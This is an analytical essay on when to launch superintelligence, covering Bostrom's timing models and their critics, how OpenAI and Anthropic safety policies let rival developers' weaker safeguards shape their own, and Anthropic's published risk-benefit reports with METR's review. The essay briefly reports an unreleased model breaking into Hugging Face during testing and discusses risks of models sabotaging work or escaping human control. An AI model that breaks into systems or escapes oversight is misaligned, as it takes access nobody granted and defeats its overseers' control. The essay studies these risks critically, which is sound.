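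The 2.5% death rate exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to a little under 0.8% of the world's population a year, close to the 0.75% that Carlsmith uses. A one-year delay would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as the 2.5% rate implies. The actual rate is lower because, although the average person has 40 years left, most people are young or middle-aged and very unlikely to die next year.

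This makes a large difference. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year. Using the actual death rate, with some allowance for the ageing of people now alive, raises the best wait from eight months to roughly ten years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 7%. For delays of many decades, the error is in the opposite direction, because hardly anyone alive today would survive an eighty-year wait. But Bostrom's main conclusion depends on the short delays.

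Bostrom first discounts future years by 3% annually, to represent people who care less about distant benefits. This usually favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of later centuries but barely changes the danger of dying soon. He then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good, which favours haste. Under that assumption, discounting can favour haste too, because impatient people don't want to put off the better life. Finally, he adds a moderate aversion to risk, because few people would bet their life on a coin toss to double the years they have left.

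| Assumptions, each added to the last | Risk 50%, cut by 1% a year | Risk 20%, cut by 10% a year | Risk 20%, cut by 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count years of life only | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| Discount the future by 3% a year | 29 years | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | No wait | 1.9 years |
| Moderate aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

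Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the results in predictable directions without overturning the basic picture. That holds for the last column, where research is fast, but in the first column reasonable people could defend any wait from zero to 29 years, with a 50% chance of extinction at stake. Nobody knows which column describes humanity's situation, because nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk from a superintelligence.

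Even in these models, a better future can justify only so much danger. With a 3% discount rate and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should never launch while the risk is above about 34%, however wonderful life would be afterwards. The better life would be, the more it matters both that people launch at some point and that the launch succeeds.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

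Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system, because they can then study it directly and use its abilities to help with the work. In his main scenarios, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year, and eventually to 2%.

This makes a pause just before launch more valuable than the same amount of time spent earlier. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the launch risk is 20% and the system would normally take five years to build. If developers could choose, their best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which would reduce the risk to about 10%. Taking the full five years and then pausing for nine months would reduce it only slightly further, to about 9%. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth",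 meaning that developers move quickly towards the capability and are then ready to slow down before full deployment.

Bostrom's advice depends on both the rush to build the system and the pause before launch. A developer who rushes but skips the pause launches at a 20% risk, twice the risk in Bostrom's plan. The pause is also much harder to carry out than the rush. Bostrom thinks the least harmful kind of pause is for the leading developer to use up its own lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he also says that any lead at present is a small number of months, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years.

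A longer pause would need a government or an international agreement, and Bostrom lists many ways either could go wrong. A national moratorium that exempts security work could move AI development into the military. A global ban might become permanent, or need enforcement that slides into totalitarianism. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and equally good reasons not to hurry towards the point where everyone's safety depends on one.

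Like Carlsmith, Bostrom thinks that other dangers could rise during a pause. He models this by doubling the yearly death rate once the system is ready to deploy. In an example with a 20% launch risk and a system that is available now, the extra deaths come to 2.5% of humanity a year, or about 200 million people. This shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about seven months but doesn't remove the case for one.

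A medical breakthrough would instead lengthen the best pause. If ordinary medicine or narrower AI cut death rates to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause for a system with a 50% launch risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to nearly 15 with a lower discount rate.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which replace a fixed launch date with a policy of launching when results are good and waiting when they are bad. His hypothetical tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes 80% of the time. They still help on average, although they don't always make the launch safer. They lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6% in one scenario, but raise it from 15.4% to 16.9% in another because good results lead people to launch about two years sooner.

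### Whether future people count

Most of the criticism concerns the people Bostrom leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds it striking that Bostrom, a founder of longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously), argues for haste by counting only people alive today. Oliver Habryka raised the same objection in the comments on the forum version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He thinks that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

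The arithmetic supports Habryka. For someone with 40 years left to live, a gamble that brings 1,400 years if it succeeds and death if it fails raises life expectancy whenever the chance of success is above 3%. By this calculation, a generation that believed an alchemist had a 5% chance of finding the elixir of life and a 95% chance of poisoning everyone should have told him to go ahead.

Bostrom replied that the person-affecting standpoint may be one part of a more complicated morality, though he doesn't think it is correct on its own. He thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but pointed out that this is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

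Even limited concern for future generations delays the optimal launch by years. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's basic model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops to about 6%. People alive today would still expect to live about 1,008 years, instead of 1,120. The launch moved back by at least four years in every case, including those that had called for an immediate launch. If people would give up half their life expectancy, the delay is at least 28 years.

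The method is crude because it fixes the size of the sacrifice in advance, regardless of whether each further year of delay is worth it. When research makes no progress, the sacrifice achieves nothing. But Binder's model supports the same conclusion. It measures only the chance that humanity survives, which is roughly what matters from the impersonal standpoint. With the same 20% launch risk, the same rate of research and a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 29 years. The increase from eight months comes from a change in what people value, with no change in the AI.

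One defender of Bostrom's approach in the forum argued that if every potential person counts, the numbers are so large that billions of real people become a rounding error. That is a fair objection to a purely impersonal view, and giving some weight to people who are dying now seems right. But it doesn't justify the shortest delays, since even a modest concern for the future makes the appropriate delay much longer.

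### Who gives consent

Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that developers should have the informed agreement of a solid majority of the world's people before they launch. He also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's model assumes they want. He expects that the average person would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He cites no survey, so this is only a guess, but Bostrom has no survey showing that people would accept a 20% chance either.

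Jan Kulveit, another forum critic, objected that Bostrom measures people's welfare but ignores much of what they want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. As he reads the surgery analogy, a planner decides on the operation without considering the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from someone else's analysis of the options. He thinks love for children and grandchildren, which favours delay, may be roughly balanced by love for parents and grandparents, which favours speed.

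Bostrom's answer about analysis is right, but the analogy with surgery still fails, because a patient who refuses surgery doesn't have it, whereas a person who refuses superintelligence is exposed to the launch along with everyone else. His own results also show that, unlike surgery on a single patient, a launch affects people whose interests differ. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He argues that a policy that prioritizes the worst off would therefore mean an earlier launch.

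That argument works only if the benefits reach them. Suppose only 3% of people received the 1,400-year lives and everyone else's life expectancy stayed the same. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would still double, to about 81 years, and a launch risk of up to 50% would be acceptable under the formula. The other 97% would bear that risk without any benefit. Bostrom treats most questions about who would receive the benefits as outside the scope of his paper.

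Consent can also be an argument against delay. If a majority votes to wait twenty years, it decides for an elderly minority who would have accepted the risk of an earlier launch and won't live to see the later one. Neither choice can have everyone's agreement, but a vote for delay, unlike a failed launch, leaves later voters free to choose again.

Kulveit expects people to use the paper to argue for acceleration and then, when challenged, to say it is only a calculation. Häggström thinks Bostrom has left himself the same defence. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he conceded to Kulveit that people might well quote it loosely. His wording makes that easier. He writes in the version on his website that it is "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum edition he uses "plausible",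 which fits the evidence better.

### Outcomes worse than death

In Bostrom's formula, the worst possible outcome of a launch is that everyone dies. Several forum readers objected that a superintelligence, or the people who control it, could instead keep large numbers of people in permanent servitude or misery. If medicine could keep people alive for centuries, their suffering could last that long too.

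How far the 97% cut-off falls depends on how bad these outcomes could be. If there is a 5% chance of a future as bad as the successful one is good, the acceptable risk of extinction on top of that 5% falls to 87%. If the bad future is ten times as bad as the good one is good, it falls to 42%. Bostrom's more detailed models would also shift, always towards more caution, but how far depends on probabilities that are even harder to estimate than the risk of extinction.

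Other readers suggested that people could live longer without superintelligence, through research on ageing or through cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a later launch. But he noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that research on ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He works out how a breakthrough would change the timing but doesn't estimate how likely one is. That estimate matters a good deal, because an early launch can be credited only with saving lives that safer methods wouldn't have saved in time.

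### Whether the wait would ever end

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suspected that anyone following its model would keep delaying and never launch. The model counts only people alive at the time, who always have about 40 years left to live on average. If a three-year delay is optimal under the model today, the reader argued, another three-year delay will be optimal next year.

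Under the formula, the arrival of new people doesn't delay the launch, as long as research reduces the risk as fast as expected. People should launch when the risk falls to a fixed threshold, which doesn't depend on the date. For example, if the launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the threshold is 19% and the best wait is 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years, so the best launch date hasn't changed.

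If the expected progress never comes, planners could keep extending the wait indefinitely. Suppose the risk is still 50% after a year and they still believe that research will cut it by 10% annually. They will again decide to wait 9.4 years. If they instead conclude that research is not making AI safer, they should launch at once under Bostrom's basic model, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. The same is true under Binder's model unless research can start making progress again. In both models, failure to make AI safer is a reason to stop waiting, which is sensible only if people have no other way to reduce either the risk from AI or the background risk.

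Bostrom also worries that the launch could be postponed endlessly. People tend to put off frightening things when the day arrives. The people in charge may also always be healthy and not very old, so they would have good personal reasons to leave the launch to their successors. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, so the danger is greatest if a single dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

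## Lowering safeguards because rivals have weaker ones

Competition may keep developers from delaying a launch indefinitely, but it also gives them a reason to launch with weaker safeguards than they would like. When a new model adds little risk because a rival's model has weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on the new model may prevent little harm. They might even cause harm by shifting customers and influence to the rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have both included versions of this reasoning in their safety policies.

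### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Before OpenAI deploys a model at the "High" threshold, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them.

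OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It has to meet four conditions:

- It can rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

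The need for confirmation constrains OpenAI, because a rumour or a forecast about a rival isn't enough. The duty to stay safer than the rival can require very little, because almost any safeguards would satisfy it if the rival has almost none. The decision would then depend on OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less formally. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards for each deployment are good enough, and one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. Weak safeguards elsewhere could therefore influence an ordinary release decision even if OpenAI has not met the four conditions.

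OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause, and would have to say so publicly if it did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026. It is unclear whether the new version will keep the clause. One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) during testing, and another, Astra, seemed close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the old framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as its first Critical model and called for stronger safeguards.

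Google DeepMind and Meta have had looser provisions. In its February 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that merely matched what people could already get would not count.

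### Anthropic's promise and its footnote

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy that sounded stricter. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk at an acceptable level. If Anthropic couldn't meet this standard of absolute risk even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights.

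A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add only a small extra risk. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. This exception was looser than OpenAI's clause because it covered rivals who had not yet crossed the threshold and did not require Anthropic to stay safer than they were.

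Version 3 replaced the promise with two lists. The first contains plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other developers do. The second contains more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone. This was a large change, because under version 2.2 Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception before falling short of its own standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the old policy as a commitment that applied regardless of what other developers did, but this overlooks the footnote.

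For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's plans for itself nearly match its recommendations for all developers. It promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to meet its own recommendation. The gap is much wider for AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including the most capable states and the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its search for weaknesses and publish reviewed risk reports. A company could do all of these useful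 things and still have a system that is too dangerous.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced version 3. Its tests had been ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had come out. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to provide some of the necessary protection. The research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody can currently secure model weights against top-priority operations by the most capable states.

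Anthropic deserves some credit for refusing to redefine its higher safety levels to make them easy to meet. A promise that nobody can keep has little value. But if a company cannot protect a model well enough, the obvious conclusion is that it shouldn't build the model yet. To justify going ahead anyway, Anthropic must also claim that holding back would make the world less safe, because others would carry on. It accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen", and reports that it introduced its present safeguards alone and at reasonable cost.

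### What Anthropic still commits to

Version 3 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both apply to AI that crosses Anthropic's capability threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protection and delay until it can. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

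Neither commitment to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or just secretive, although that is probably the most likely situation and the one in which people most need protection. Anthropic remains free to pause, and has said so explicitly in the policy since version 3.1. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover.

OpenAI and Anthropic treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is unsafe before it can lower its requirements, while Anthropic's commitments to delay take effect only if it is confident that it is well ahead or that its rivals are safe. This difference matters a good deal because developers rarely know much about each other's unreleased models.

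| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic standard | Sufficiently minimise severe risk | Keep risk acceptable | Carry out company plans |
| Evidence about rivals | Confirmed release without comparable safeguards | Rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Needed before commitments to delay apply |
| Must stay safer than the rival? | Yes | No | No, but must match rivals if all are safe |
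| If the evidence is unclear | Requirements stay in place | Requirements stay in place | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic must explain itself more fully when it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry but justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own marginal risk is small. It must then publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

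Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these risk reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must also explicitly approve. The trust can also demand an external review. OpenAI's clause has no comparable step, and the company's leadership decides with oversight from a board committee.

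Anthropic itself decides whether these rules apply, which is a weakness. If it persuades itself that the absolute risk is low, or that marginal risk played only a minor role, it can go ahead without the additional approval. An outside reviewer would be better placed to judge this. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

### Why a careful developer might keep up

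The case for weaker safeguards in a race has five steps:

1. Strong safeguards, or a pause, cost a careful developer time, money and customers.
2. Its rivals carry on at about the same speed, with weaker safeguards.
3. The developers with the weakest protection now set the pace.
4. The careful developer loses access to the most capable models for its safety research, and governments and other companies pay less attention to it.
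5. The world therefore faces more risk than if the careful developer had weakened its safeguards and kept up.

The argument fails if a developer can slow down without losing much, if its rivals would slow down too, or if a company in second place has nearly as much influence as the leader. Even if the other steps hold, the last one requires comparing two quantities that nobody has measured.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a somewhat different defense of staying at the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that his "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and making others want to copy them, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He reports that after a few candidates mention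 a practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it.

Amodei's account of how one company might improve others is believable, but it is a reason to have better safeguards than rivals. A company that relaxes a safeguard to keep up can no longer use it to attract recruits. His argument therefore supports keeping a careful developer in business, and perhaps near the front, but gives little support to lowering safeguards to stay there.

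Although being ahead gives a company more influence over others, Amodei admits that it "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) concentrates on this admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, it draws other companies into competing on both. He doesn't think the gain justifies this, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Amodei also accepts that a company in second place can set an example, though a less powerful one, so the benefit of being first is smaller than it might seem.

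Other critics object more to the acceleration of AI development than to any particular safeguard. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some because they think it has brought the industry closer to building such AI. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

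Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. That worry is serious, but it doesn't justify weak safeguards now if democracies have time to spare. Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, a view Mowshowitz notes with approval.

### Five small risks

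Suppose five developers each release a system with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each considers 2% small compared with what the others are doing. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

No developer has to take responsibility for the total risk of 9.6%, because each can correctly say that withdrawing its own system would only lower the risk to 7.8%.

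Withdrawing would nevertheless lower the total by 1.8 percentage points. To offset this, a developer's presence would have to reduce the risk from each of the other four from at least 2.5% or so to 2%. A careful company might make its rivals that much safer if they copy its safeguards or lose customers to it. But competition could also make them less safe. If the other four would pose a risk of only 1.8% each without the pressure to keep up, the fifth developer's withdrawal would reduce the total from 9.6% to 7.0%.

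Deciding whether to weaken safeguards requires a separate comparison, between the total risk with strong safeguards and the total with weak ones. Suppose the careful developer poses a 1% risk with strong safeguards and 2% with weak ones, while each of its four rivals poses a 2% risk either way. The total risk is then 8.7% with strong safeguards and 9.6% with weak ones. To offset that increase, the influence that the developer keeps by weakening its safeguards would have to cut each rival's risk from 2% to about 1.75%. Only influence that comes from the customers, money or time gained by being less careful counts.

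Independence is a reasonable assumption if the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, since each new system is another chance for something to go wrong. If all five systems shared the same flaw, though, the total would be closer to 2%. Misuse can work differently, because an attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one model. Suppose the risk of an attack is 2% as long as any of five equally useful models is unprotected, and zero if all five are protected. If only one developer strengthens its safeguards, the attacker uses another model and the risk stays at 2%. Each developer's marginal risk is then zero, even though the five together create a 2% risk of an attack.

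The case for a clause like OpenAI's is strongest when attackers can avoid a filter by switching to another company's model, because the filter then prevents little harm but still blocks legitimate research. But joint action would also achieve the most in this situation, and one developer's strict safeguards can make it easier. If four of five companies already protect their models, a government has only one left to deal with. Models would also rarely be perfect substitutes in practice. An attacker who fails to get past one model's safeguards may succeed with another model, so each additional unprotected model gives the attacker another chance.

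Developers who use each other as baselines can also lower each other's standards. Suppose the safeguards of five companies stop 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 90% of dangerous requests. If the first four each decide that they only need to be slightly safer than the fifth, they could all fall to just above 90%. The average share of dangerous requests that get through would rise from 4% to nearly 10%. OpenAI's rule would stop the decline there, because a company that uses it must remain safer than the rival it cites. Without that requirement, the fifth company could cite the other four to justify weakening its own safeguards, and the decline could continue.

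Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. But those risks depend partly on how rivals respond to what Anthropic does. If Anthropic and its rivals treat each other's safeguards as fixed, each will underestimate the effect of its own decision. This may already be happening, since the Future of Life Institute found that leading developers cited competitors when they weakened their pledges to pause.

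### Developers that slowed down

Recent events don't fit the claim that a leading company cannot slow down unless its rivals do too. After the Hugging Face breach, Constantin reports, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest frontier run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. It took these steps without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

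Anthropic followed on 30 November 2026 by delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and tighten security around its weights. Nolan reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of the dozens it had already moved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

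One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks. Investors may have expected the delay to be short, or been reacting to other news. But the rise counts against the idea that caution automatically lowers a company's share price. It also matters that both companies chose to slow down when they could have looked for reasons to lower their requirements. Six weeks is only a small test of the race argument, though, which may be wrong about delays of a month or two and right about delays of a year, by which time a rival could have released several better models.

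Anthropic has also roughly indicated how much competition limits its caution. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic, acting alone, will try a wait of only 14 days. Some of the difference may exist because this is a trial, but the rest suggests that a rule binding every developer would produce much stronger safeguards than Anthropic is willing to adopt alone.

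Such a rule may be achievable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among frontier developers, backed by governments, to keep safety in step with capabilities. If OpenAI and Anthropic both want to slow down together, neither can easily treat the other's speed as fixed. Their situation resembles Carlsmith's example of two countries that race only because each expects the other to. Other developers might refuse to join, but an agreement between two of the leaders would still weaken the case for either to lower its safeguards.

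### How to tell whether staying in helped

Anthropic's best evidence of its influence is that other companies have copied it. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies later introduced comparable filters against biological weapons. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that two of its standard reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy.

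It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Anthropic based its policy on an idea from METR, and the White House was already pressing companies for voluntary commitments in 2023. A written framework is also easy to copy. The filters are better evidence because they cost money and annoy customers, so a company is less likely to adopt them just for show. The evidence would be stronger if rivals adopted filters soon after Anthropic did, in areas where no law required them and no government was asking for them, and if outside tests showed that the filters worked.

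Customers are another possible source of evidence. A careful developer reduces risk by winning users from a more dangerous model, but not by selling to people who would otherwise have used no AI, and sales figures don't distinguish between these groups. Even when users do switch, the risk may not fall much, because the few people who want to cause a catastrophe have a strong reason to stay with the model with weaker safeguards.

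Any such benefit has to outweigh the harm from accelerating AI development. Researchers could check whether rivals bring forward their own releases, or shorten their safety testing, after a careful developer launches a stronger model. They could also compare how often other companies copied that developer's safeguards when it was in the lead and when it was behind. If they copied them nearly as often when it was behind, it could have spent more time on safety without losing much influence.

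None of this would show that weaker safeguards helped unless the developer could identify a safeguard it had relaxed and a reduction in risk elsewhere that depended on relaxing it. Neither company's policy gives such an example. Anthropic's delay at least makes it possible to test the claim that caution drives users towards more dangerous systems. If few customers leave during the delay, and rivals neither speed up nor do less testing, Anthropic will find it harder to argue that competition prevents it from waiting longer next time.

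## Anthropic's published weighing of risk and benefit

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish regular Risk Reports. Each includes a *risk-benefit determination*, a written judgement of whether the benefits of Anthropic's systems justify their remaining risks. In the first two reports, from February and August 2026, Anthropic assessed net risk while its own products depended on the result. Both times, it concluded that continuing its work passes a cost-benefit test for society.

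### What Anthropic counted in February

In February, Anthropic assessed the risks of all its activities together, including models that only its own staff use. It considered four dangers: sabotage by its own models, heavily automated research that upsets the balance of power or escapes human control, known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and novel kinds of these weapons. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks as very low.

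Anthropic counted as benefits only what it adds beyond the industry as a whole. This is right, because people would have capable AI even without Anthropic. It puts extra effort into useful applications, such as software for genomics research and discounts of 70 to 75% for non-profit organisations. It develops safety techniques and tries to make them cheap enough for other companies to adopt. It also tells governments and the public what its models can do, and thinks people take it more seriously because those models are among the best.

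The work on cheaper safety techniques is the most convincing item. Academics can invent a safeguard, but they can't easily find out what it costs to run on a product with millions of users. A company that brings that cost down gives its rivals one less excuse for not using the safeguard. Informing the public can do some good even if no rival copies anything.

Anthropic also conceded that it may be speeding up other AI developers. Rivals can train their models on Claude's outputs (*distillation*), or learn from leaks and by studying its products. Its commercial success attracts investment to the field, and its demand for computing power encourages suppliers to build more. Even if its own safeguards work, it may be helping others reach dangerous capabilities sooner and with less protection.

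Anthropic is undecided about whether accelerating AI progress raises the risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Very capable AI might also arrive while computing power is still fairly scarce, which would limit how abruptly it could advance. And it might arrive while developers still use training methods that Anthropic considers less likely to produce dangerous goals.

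The four ratings leave out acceleration. For each danger, Anthropic considers the marginal risk from its own systems and the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Acceleration is a problem because other developers may have worse practices, a possibility the second assessment excludes.

Anthropic makes the determination in one paragraph. It believes the risks are low, mentions acceleration as a caveat that is difficult to analyse, and concludes that its work so far passes the test because the work keeps the company "in position to carry out a number of potentially beneficial activities".

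### Benefits and risks in different units

Anthropic did not measure any of these benefits in the same units as the risks. For example, it reported that more than 10,000 scientists had used its research tools in the previous 28 days, which shows that the tools are popular but not that a catastrophe has become less likely.

The risks have at least a rough unit. Anthropic gives priority to kinds of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose, as an invented figure, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its models do this. The expected increase is then

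0.001 × 50% = 0.05%

of whatever the likelihood was before. To offset it, Anthropic's good works would have to make catastrophe only one part in 2,000 less likely. A company that persuades even one rival to adopt a useful safeguard could plausibly achieve that, so a short determination may be reasonable when the direct risk really is very low.

But if acceleration raises the probability of a catastrophe by just 1% in relative terms, it does twenty times as much harm as the sabotage. The benefits would then have to be about twenty-one times as large to offset both as to offset the sabotage alone. The answer depends mostly on acceleration. Anthropic did not estimate its effect and could not say whether it was good or bad.

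The determination also compares Anthropic as it is with Anthropic no longer at the frontier, not with Anthropic under stronger safeguards. A company could pass that test while leaving out a safeguard it could easily have added without losing its place at the frontier.

Anthropic came closest to weighing stronger safeguards in its discussion of novel weapons. Filters broad enough to cover every relevant use could hold back valuable research in the life sciences. Anthropic gave no figures and was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would justify holding back that research.

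### The August determination

The August report runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. It introduced Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic uses only internally and that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a section-by-section review, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic again acknowledged that it speeds up other developers through distillation, the spread of its research, and investors who see what is possible and profitable. These developers also use Claude in their own AI work, against its terms of service.

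Anthropic measured part of the distillation problem. The security blog ai.rud.is explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that the company tested its defences, which replace some of a model's visible reasoning with summaries, by training base models on transcripts from its own products. The defences clearly reduced the coding and cyberattack skills these models gained, but the results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the protection "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it. The tests show that Anthropic can study at least some of its effect on the field by experiment, though they don't measure how much sooner a rival would reach a dangerous capability.

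The list of benefits had grown and now included the decision to hold Mythos Preview back from general release while selected defenders used it, Anthropic's red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and its support for state safety laws. Anthropic also counted its robust safeguards, its publications about risk, and its work on the character and welfare of its models. In Mowshowitz's account, none of these comes with an estimate of how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe.

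Some of the items may also be double-counted. Anthropic's risk ratings are already lower because of its safeguards, so the safeguards can be a separate benefit only if they also make other companies safer. Likewise, releasing a dangerous model carefully mostly avoids a harm that Anthropic would otherwise have caused. The delay lowered background risk only if defenders used the time to fix weaknesses that others would have exploited.

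Mowshowitz sees some merit in several of the claims, but thinks they fall far short of what he had hoped for from Anthropic. In August, the company reached the same verdict as in February, although the risks had risen. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company was not slowing development broadly. In February, Anthropic had not named a level of risk that would change its verdict, so readers could not tell how close the August risks were to that level.

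### METR's review

METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and saw some unpublished material. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, causing a catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the evidence in the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Part of the evidence was a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

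A survey of sixteen people is too small to rule out much. Even if they were a random sample and had all answered no, up to 17% of all staff could still answer yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. With only 15 answers, the limit is 18%, so the missing answer makes little statistical difference, although it is an odd mistake in such a small survey.

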